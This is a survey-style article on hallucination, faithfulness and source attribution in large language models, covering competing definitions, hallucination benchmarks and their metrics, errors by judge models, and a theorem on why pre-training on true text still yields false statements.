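# Hallucination, faithfulness and source attribution in large language models

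## What counts as hallucination, and what an output can be checked against

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, summarize documents and look things up. The models' output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false, and some has no support in the documents a user supplied or in the model's training text. Researchers call such output hallucination, although they disagree about what the word covers and a few would rather drop it. Readers also usually have no way to tell which text, if any, a claim in a model's answer came from.

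### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model then picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over the answer's tokens:

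P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An answer can have a high probability in this sense and still be false.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text and change the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The loss, their measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, credit this stage with the model's grasp of syntax, reasoning ability and knowledge of the world. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can output from its weights without help from the prompt. That knowledge stops at a cutoff date, after which the developers collected no more text.

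A pre-trained model continues text, so developers fine-tune it to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, developers train a second model to predict those rankings, and they then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the second model.

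Pre-training and fine-tuning are finished by the time someone uses the model, but the prompt can change with each use. The prompt, or context, is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents. Many systems also perform retrieval, searching a collection or the web and placing what they find in the prompt. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, count the prompt among the ways of adapting a model to a task, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A claim in an answer may therefore come from pre-training text, fine-tuning data, the prompt or a mixture of these.

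### Definitions from summarization research

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a favourable sense and described a program adding plausible detail to sharpen a blurred picture or fill a hole in one. In language research it came to mean a fault, but definitions of that fault differed. Among the definitions that *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects from 2017 onward, one requires the content to be incorrect and unsupported by any information, while several others require only that fluent text be unfaithful to its source.

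Summarization offered a clean setting for defining hallucination because a summary can be checked against its source document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the document did not support, either directly or through paraphrase or sound inference. The paper distinguished two types of hallucination by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, a BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system's summary included the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which recombines words from the article into a claim the article does not support. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside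 the document, such as the first name "Nigel", which another system gave to Goldsmith.

Ji and colleagues kept both terms but defined them by the output's logical relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. The two tests mostly agree, but they can classify the same phrase differently. The article about Goldsmith neither confirms nor rules out that Khan had once been mayor, so the phrase that Maynez and colleagues classified as intrinsic looks extrinsic by the later test.

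Under either version, a summary is checked against the document, and not for whether it is true. The Goldsmith article never gives the year of the election, so a summary that correctly adds "2016" contains what Maynez and colleagues called a factual hallucination, which is true information that is absent from the document. They considered such additions acceptable when they improve the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. A strict rule against them is awkward because human writers break it too. In their study, annotators checked summaries of 500 articles by four systems of that period, along with the sentences BBC journalists had written for the same articles. All three annotators agreed on a hallucination in at least 73% of each system's summaries and in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences. The journalists knew things that their articles left out, whereas more than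 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

How much added information matters also depends on the task. Ji and colleagues found that tolerance for it is low in summarization and in turning tables into prose, and higher in open-ended conversation, where users want an engaging partner. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines unsupported information as an error when the task demands strict adherence to the given text, but not when the task asks for new information.

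### Factuality, faithfulness and the training data

The summarization scheme does not work for chatbots, because most questions to them come with no document attached. Huang and colleagues therefore divided hallucinations into two types. Factuality hallucinations conflict with verifiable facts about the world or cannot be verified against them. Examples include an answer that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone, and one that says the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness hallucinations are inconsistent with what the user supplied or with the rest of the answer. Examples include a summary that places the source of the Nile in some mountains when the original text places it in the Great Lakes region, and a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3.

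The faithfulness category also includes failures to follow instructions. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", Huang and colleagues count this as a hallucination, although the sentence is true, no document contradicts it, and most people would call the error a misunderstanding.

The split is still in common use. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), an Arabic test of hallucination, adopts it and counts content without support in the prompt as unfaithful even when it is correct.

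Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) objected in *HalluLens* that this scheme conflates two problems. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the information available to the model, either in the prompt (intrinsic hallucination) or in the training data (extrinsic hallucination). Their definition does not cover factuality. Suppose a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021. After the Paris Games of 2024 this answer is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. They do count it as a hallucination when a model describes the book collection of "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

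Bang and colleagues argue partly that the two failures need different remedies. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but doesn't add to its knowledge. Retrieval can supply missing facts, but doesn't by itself teach a model where its knowledge ends. A developer who combines both failures into one score can't tell which remedy is working. Bang and colleagues add that judging truth requires an authority outside the system, sometimes a controversial one, whereas consistency with the prompt and training data can in principle be checked internally. They therefore class TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions about popular misconceptions, as a test of factuality.

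The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed across these papers. In 2020 it referred to material from outside the document. *HalluLens* uses it for conflict with the training data, and its wording for "intrinsic" covers content that the prompt does not support, even if the prompt does not contradict it. Ji and colleagues counted it as hallucination when a model recited a private phone number from its training text, since the number was not in the source. Under the *HalluLens* definition, the recitation is not an extrinsic hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

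### One sentence, three checks

Most of the disagreement disappears once the three comparisons are kept apart. Take the sentence "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb."

The claim that Edison invented the light bulb is false when checked against the world, because he improved on earlier designs. Huang and colleagues use it as an example of a factual error. But the claim very probably has support in the training data, since it is popular and any large collection of web pages is likely to contain it many times, along with some pages that correct it. A model that outputs the claim may therefore have learned its training data accurately.

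An output can be checked against the prompt only if the prompt contains relevant information. If the user only asked who invented the light bulb, the prompt contains nothing to check the answer against. If the user asked for a summary of a museum leaflet on the bulbs that came before Edison's, the claim that Edison invented the light bulb contradicts the leaflet. If the leaflet itself repeats the myth, a summary that repeats it is faithful to the leaflet but still false.

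The table lists these cases and others, with their labels under each of the two main definitions. The entries for training data are assumptions about a typical model.

| Output | Prompt | Training data | World | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison invented the light bulb (bare question) | silent | supports | false | factuality hallucination | none |
| The same, as summary of an accurate leaflet | contradicts | supports | false | both kinds | intrinsic |
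| The same, as summary of a leaflet with the myth | supports | supports | false | factuality hallucination | none |
| The 2024 Olympics were in Paris (the document has Cape Town) | contradicts | supports | true | faithfulness hallucination | intrinsic |
| "2016" added to the summary of the mayoral article | silent | supports | true | faithfulness, if read strictly | intrinsic, if read strictly |
| A description of the Storyhouse bookshop | silent | no support | false | factuality hallucination | extrinsic |
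| A lucky guess at an obscure person's birthday | silent | no support | true | none | extrinsic |

Opinions differ on the case in the last row. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, classes a correct statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it, reasoning that the model had no basis for it. Although the guess did no harm to the person who asked, it is a reason for caution when deciding whether to trust the model's next answer.

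The Edison row matters more in practice because popular errors are common and users ask about them. A user who repeats the myth in an essay is wrong whatever the training data contained. An engineer trying to prevent the error needs to know whether the model reproduced its sources correctly, because if it did, the fix lies in the data or in retrieval. A definition that checks outputs against the facts therefore suits the user, and one that checks them against the training data suits the engineer.

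### Weaknesses of the definitions

The training-data standard is hard to apply because developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check a claim against it. Bang and colleagues work around this by asking about Wikipedia articles, which they assume nearly every advanced model has trained on, and about invented things, which no training set should contain. When sources conflict, they accept a claim if any part of the training data supports it. Under this rule, a model trained on a web-scale collection could repeat its flat-earth claims and miracle cures without hallucinating.

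The meaning of "support" is also less clear than it seems. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* formally classifies a statement as a hallucination if no single training example supports it. Suppose one page says a chemist was born in a certain village and another places that village in Slovenia. "The chemist was born in Slovenia" follows from the two pages together but from neither alone, so the condition as written would classify a sound inference as a hallucination.

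In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), the computational linguist Kees van Deemter examined existing classifications of hallucination in systems that turn data into text. He found that researchers remained unclear about basic matters, and proposed rebuilding the categories from the logical relations between input and output. One benefit of this approach is that it covers omissions as well as additions. A summary of a drug trial that leaves out the deaths may contain no unsupported claims, so it would not count as a hallucination under most definitions that cover only false or unsupported content. Xu and colleagues do list omission as a type of hallucination, for tasks that require a complete account.

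Hallucinations also differ in severity. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, criticizes the many datasets that label each output only as hallucinated or not. Such labels count a serious error the same as a minor one. In a summary of a consultation between doctor and patient, for example, an invented report that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while an invented report that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not.

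Researchers still disagree about what counts as hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Bang and colleagues in separating hallucination from factuality, while *HalluScore*, from the same month, does not separate them.

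### The dispute over the word

Other critics accept that the phenomenon exists but dislike its name. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model that produces a false date has not misperceived anything. Ji and colleagues nonetheless defend the term by analogy, since hallucinated text also appears to be based on something real and is hard to tell from text that is. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, traces the term through both the development and the promotion of AI, and treats the choice of label as consequential.

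One alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for a false account that a person gives to fill a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. The term fits the Storyhouse answer well but the Cape Town case poorly, because there the relevant text was in the prompt and no gap needed filling. It also already has a narrower technical use in work on semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes as a way to detect confabulations.

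In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the blunter term "bullshit", which they took from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, and what he produces need not be false. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that chatbots produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense because they cannot be concerned with truth and were designed to produce text that looks as if it were aimed at truth. They distinguish hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead someone about one's aims, from soft bullshit, which does not. They think chatbots produce at least the soft kind, and that whether chatbots also produce the hard kind depends on whether it makes sense to ascribe intentions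 to them. They think the label matters because policymakers and the public reason from such descriptions.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt was describing people. It argues that his concept does not apply to a system that is not an agent, and that the danger is simulated expertise without logical grounding. Soft bullshit is meant to avoid this objection by dropping the intention to mislead. But it still requires indifference to truth, and something that cannot care about truth may not be indifferent to it in the way that makes a bullshitter blameworthy.

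A more practical drawback of the term "bullshit" is that researchers can't use it to count errors, as they can with "hallucination", despite that word's faults. On Frankfurt's account, true statements can be bullshit too, and the argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater applies to a chatbot's correct answers as much as to its false ones. They would probably accept this, and it is fair to say that the same process produces both.

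From here on, hallucination means fluent, plausible output that is false or unsupported when compared with the world, the prompt or the training data. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a given text, usually the prompt. This definition of hallucination is broader than the one in *HalluLens*. It lets us present together results from researchers who define the word differently, as long as we name the standard of comparison, so we do that each time we use the word. The definition excludes answers in the wrong language or format, and fiction that a user asked for. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also separates such fiction from hallucination, as deliberate creativity.

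### Two senses of attribution

Attribution can mean finding a text that agrees with a claim, or finding the text that led the model to produce it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

Corroborative attribution means finding a source that supports the claim. The test may be whether the claim matches the source word for word, is a valid paraphrase of it, or follows from it (entailment). The source can be any document, and whether it supports the claim doesn't depend on which model produced the claim.

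Contributive attribution looks for text that made a difference to the output. For a training document s, Worledge and colleagues define it by comparing a model trained on all the training data with a second model trained on the same data without s. One version of the test measures how much the loss on the answer differs between the two models. The other checks whether the second model's answer still supports the original claim. In their example, the first model is asked for the diameter of the moon and answers "3,475 kilometers". If the second model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", its answer no longer supports that claim, so s counts as a contributor. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the meaning is unchanged and s does not count.

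Suppose a chatbot answers the moon question from its weights, and the software then runs a search, finds an astronomy page with the same figure and attaches a link. The page is accurate and supports the answer, so the link works as a corroborative attribution. But the model produced the answer before the search began, and if the page went online last week, the model cannot have trained on it either. A reader would be wrong to take the link as showing where the answer came from.

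Researchers can apply the same test to the prompt by deleting a passage, running the model again and comparing the answers. This takes much less compute than testing a training document, which would mean retraining the model without it. Retraining is infeasible for a large model, so researchers have to estimate the result. Even an exact result might not identify a source. The diameter of the moon appears on many web pages, and removing any one of them would probably leave the answer unchanged. In that case, no single page contributed according to the second version of the test, although the pages together supplied the fact.

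## How hallucination is measured, and how often it happens now

A language model's measured hallucination rate depends on what researchers ask, whether the model can search the web, and what they compare its answers with. Some tests ask short factual questions that the model answers from memory. Others break long answers into claims and check each one, and others require the model to stay within a given document. Published rates for leading models range from a few percent to more than half, partly because research teams count different things and divide by different totals.

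### Short questions answered from memory

The simplest test uses questions with one short answer that the researchers already know. The model answers without documents or search, and a second model, the grader, compares its response with the answer key. In OpenAI's SimpleQA, a well-known example published in 2024, Wei and colleagues chose questions whose answers should not change over time, and graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These tests measure factuality, since the key is treated as a record of what is true.

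Models that can search the web have little room left to improve on SimpleQA. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so that score is close to the ceiling.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a harder test called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. A software agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the poor ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it discarded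 a question about the date of the last change to the Python documentation.

The model under test gets no tools. Its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The grader then puts each response into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the key is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as an abstention. Write c, p, i and a for the number of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained answers. Accuracy is c divided by all questions, which rewards guessing because a guess is sometimes right and an abstention never is. Jackson and colleagues therefore added two other measures:

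Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers it by as much as a right answer raises it, and an abstention does not lower it. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

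### Why two models can both be called best

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest setting. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answered about 12% of questions incorrectly and about 9% partly or not at all. Its hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

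Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on the same board, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. But it must also have answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score can be no higher than 64. That score is 100 × (c − 0.04(1 − c)), where c is now Carbon's accuracy as a fraction, so c can be at most about 0.65.

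Suppose Carbon is at that limit. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 65 correctly and only one or two incorrectly, compared with 79 and 12 for Fable 5.2. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, as the net score assumes, Fable 5.2 is better. Carbon is better once a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That threshold would rise to about 2.9 if Carbon's accuracy were only 50%. Someone drafting quiz questions, who will check them anyway, might prefer Fable 5.2, but someone who will act on a drug dose without checking it has good reason to prefer Carbon.

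A model with a low hallucination rate can still be unreliable when it does answer. The table shows this with three models from the test's launch in November 2025, Fable 5.2, and a hypothetical model that declines every question. The numbers of wrong and unanswered questions are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Partly right or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
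|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026, version 1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | about 57% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 4.8 | 48% |
| GPT-5, high effort (November 2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | about −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | about −6 | 26% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, but its accuracy was so low that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Something similar may explain why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current leaderboard, at 8%. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

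Scores were poor in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so the imaginary model in the last row would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the metric and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for errors, which would lift a model that answers everything and gets half right from 0 to 25. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the leader varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

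The score rose from 4.8 to 67, but the two figures come from different sets of questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000, removing questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and it warns against comparing scores across the versions. Most models score lower on the new set, so an easier test can't explain the rise. Leaked questions are also unlikely to explain it, because across 86 models, scores on the new public questions and on the private ones differed by only 0.2 points on average.

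Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is higher than the 48% that Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier, even though the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 31% to 12%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model gets wrong or abstains on, and that group shrank from 64% of the test to 21%. A model can therefore make far fewer errors and still have a higher rate if its abstentions fall by a larger proportion.

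### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can also test abstention by asking about something invented, as Bang and colleagues did with an imaginary bookshop. This requires no answer key, because any description the model gives is wrong.

A good result on invented names may not carry over to real but obscure subjects. Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for fictitious artworks and paper titles as for real ones that few people know, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined to answer more often when the item was fictitious and hallucinated more when it was real. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because invented titles don't appear in the training data, while obscure real ones appear just enough for a model to attempt a guess. If they are right, tests with invented names underestimate how often models hallucinate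 on users' specialist questions.

### Long answers, checked claim by claim

Most people ask chatbots for explanations several paragraphs long, which can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which breaks a long answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements a reader can check separately, and reports the share that a reference source supports. They applied it to biographies, with Wikipedia as the source.

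Wikipedia doesn't cover everything, so Wei and colleagues replaced it with web search in 2024. Their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, uses a language model to extract the claims and write a Google query for each one. The model uses the results to write another query, up to five in all, and then decides whether the results support the claim. Researchers still use SAFE widely, but the question set that came with it, LongFact, is now too easy. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family got about 1% of its claims wrong even without browsing. SAFE also relies only on the short snippets on the results page, so it may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a footnote or table deep in a document, or accept a false one if the snippet is ambiguous.

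Fan and colleagues responded with HalluHard, which is harder in several ways. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. In every turn, the model under test must support its factual claims with citations in the text.

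For everything except programming, judging begins with a language model extracting the claims that come with a citation. For each claim, a planning model searches for the cited source up to five times, stopping early if it has enough evidence. The software then opens the most promising pages, including PDFs, and selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. A judge model decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

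Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate in the study, at 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.2-thinking with search at 38.2%. Without search, their rates were 60.0% and 53.8%, and the small GPT-5-nano reached 85.1%. Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. Subtracting the reference failures from the total gives the share of claims whose cited work exists but does not support them.

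| Setup, research questions | Cited work missing or misdescribed | Content unsupported | Either failure | Work exists but does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

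Search removed most of the missing references for both models. It also halved the share of claims that cited a real paper that didn't support them for Opus 4.5, but for GPT-5.2-thinking that share barely changed and stayed just under half of all claims. A reader who clicks the link and finds a real paper has therefore ruled out only the rarer problem. Fan and colleagues think the models differed partly because they used different sources. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results.

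More reasoning before the answer reduced hallucination in some models but not others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and between 25.7% and 33.5% with it on, though the rate was higher at medium effort than at low. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Outside programming, rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones.

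The 30% figure for Opus 4.5 is not the share of false statements an ordinary user would see, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects and counted only claims that came with a citation. A true claim also counts as a hallucination if the paper cited for it says something else. The average combines percentages of claims with percentages of responses, because in programming the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains a single made-up package, import or function call. The models date from around late 2025, and several generations have followed. Within the study, the newer and larger models in a family nearly always had lower rates. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 58.8%, down from 71.8% for GPT-5. The best current models would probably score below 30% on the same questions, though it is hard to guess by how much.

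### Answers that must stay within a document

Researchers can test faithfulness directly when a user supplies a document. In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, the model receives a long document and a request, and is told to answer from the document alone. Judge models first reject responses that don't address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the rest. Without the first step, a model could score well by writing one safe but useless sentence. The judges come from several companies because a judge may favour models from its own maker.

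The longest-running public comparison is probably the hallucination leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software. Each model summarizes a set of short passages, and a detection model called HHEM looks for statements that the passage doesn't support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which describes the work, dates the leaderboard to 2023. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

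Vectara calculates the rate only over the articles that a model actually summarizes, and reports the share it summarized as a separate "answer rate". The two have to be read together because a model can lower its error rate by declining difficult articles. For example, a model that summarizes 1,000 articles and makes errors in 80 of the summaries has a rate of 8%. If it had declined the 100 hardest articles, and those accounted for 40 of the errors, its rate would be 40/900, or 4.4%, with no improvement in the summaries it did write. AA-Omniscience instead includes abstentions in the denominator, so every abstention lowers the rate by definition.

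Every model's hallucination rate went up when Vectara moved to a stricter dataset and reworded the prompt. The increase came from these changes to the test, not from the models becoming less faithful. A rate of a few percent on the older leaderboard therefore described how models did on that set of passages, and quoting it as a general property of a model overstated the result.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* also introduces a new judge, FaithJudge, because existing detectors missed too much or flagged the wrong things. FaithJudge is a language model that is given human-labelled examples of hallucinations before it judges a new response. The paper reports that these examples substantially improve automatic evaluation. The FaithJudge leaderboard covers question answering and turning data into text, as well as summarization.

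Newer tests check faithfulness as part of a longer piece of work. In the current version of a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, models produce legal documents for 120 private tasks, and a panel of three judge models compares each document with the source files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This seems closer to how a law firm would treat a brief with an invented fact. It also avoids the problem Reiter raised about counting trivial and serious errors alike, at least if the judges agree on what is material.

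### Errors by the judges

Nearly all of these scores depend on one language model judging another, so the judge's mistakes affect the scores. To measure these mistakes, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from 10 responses to research questions. The work took around 10 hours because the students had to understand the papers first. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts about content. HalluHard's judge agreed with the students' consensus on 87.9% of these verdicts, an OpenAI model with web search on 84.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. All three automatic judges reached at least 94% agreement on whether the cited work exists.

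With only about 120 claims, the uncertainty around 87.9% is roughly six points either way, so the study can't establish that HalluHard's judge is better than the OpenAI model, though it costs about a third as much. All the claims also came from one subject area, and agreement may differ for legal cases.

An error rate of 12% in the judge matters more than it may seem to. Let t be the true share of hallucinated claims, and suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whichever way the truth lies. The reported rate is then

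reported rate = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

If the judge's error rate is 12% in both directions (e = 0.12), a reported hallucination rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 24%, and a model that never hallucinated would still get 12%. Real judges may not err equally in both directions, and one that mostly overlooks unsupported claims would make the reported rate too low. In either case, a judge of this quality can distinguish a model with a 30% rate from one with a 60% rate, but it can't reliably rank two models with rates of a few percent.

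Short answers are easier to judge because the grader has the answer key, but the rules still leave room for dispute. Jackson and colleagues instructed their grader to mark "1.5" as incorrect when the key gives the software version as "1.5.0", so an answer that many programmers would accept counts as a hallucination. Another example in the instructions is a question about which philosopher proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment. A model that says it doesn't know, but that it might have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, is marked as abstaining, although Ginet is the right answer. The distinction between partly correct and incorrect answers matters most, because both formulas treat partly correct answers the same as abstentions.

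Artificial Analysis has also changed its grader. It first used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than the three other models it tried. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that model's successor with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, again citing strong agreement with human judgment. It changed the graders of two other tests at the same time, and most models' scores on its overall index, which combines many benchmarks, changed by less than a point.

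Wrong answer keys limit how high a model can score. If 3% of the keys are wrong, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, a model that knew every answer would score about 97%, and the other 3% would be counted as hallucinations. As models improve, wrong keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors. The leading score that Fan and colleagues cite for SimpleQA with search leaves 4.9% of questions unanswered or marked wrong, and wrong keys could account for more than half of those.

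## Why pre-training on true text still produces false statements

Some of the text that language models train on is false, but removing every error would not be enough to eliminate hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, proved that a model pre-trained on a finite body of entirely true text will still make false statements if it fits that text well and the text leaves some facts out. They proved this by comparing the task of producing a true statement with the task of recognizing one. Because they assume the training text is true, a false statement both conflicts with the world and lacks support in the training data, so it counts as a hallucination by either standard.

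### Using a language model as a classifier

A language model computes a probability for any text, so it can also classify statements as valid if their probability is above some cutoff and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues consider how this classifier would do on a test. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text and are therefore valid. The other half are plausible errors, drawn uniformly at random.

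Write V for the set of plausible valid statements, E for the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. Let p(x) be the probability of statement x in the source of the training text, and p̂(x) its probability under the model. The cutoff is 1/|E|. Theorem 1 in the paper is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
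- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the mixed test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements per error. It is small for most facts, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of statements above the cutoff. It is the gap between the model's total probability for those statements and their actual share of the source text.

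The theorem holds for any model and requires only that the source contain no errors. If the last two terms are small, a model's error rate in generating statements is at least about twice its error rate in classifying them.

Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data. One date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier labels all of them invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

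### Why the theorem holds

The proof compares the two tasks separately for statements above the cutoff and for the rest.

Above the cutoff, the classifier's only mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each error has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, because errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely. The model generates each of these mislabeled errors with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. So for statements above the cutoff, the generation error is at least twice the classification error.

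Let B be the set of statements whose probability under the model is at or below the cutoff. The classifier's only mistakes in B are valid statements that it labels invalid. The source contains only valid statements, so these mistakes have a total weight of p(B)/2 in the test, and twice that is p(B). The model's own probability of generating something in B is at least p(B) − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because B contains at most |V| of them, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The remainder, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors. Adding the results for the two sets of statements gives the theorem.

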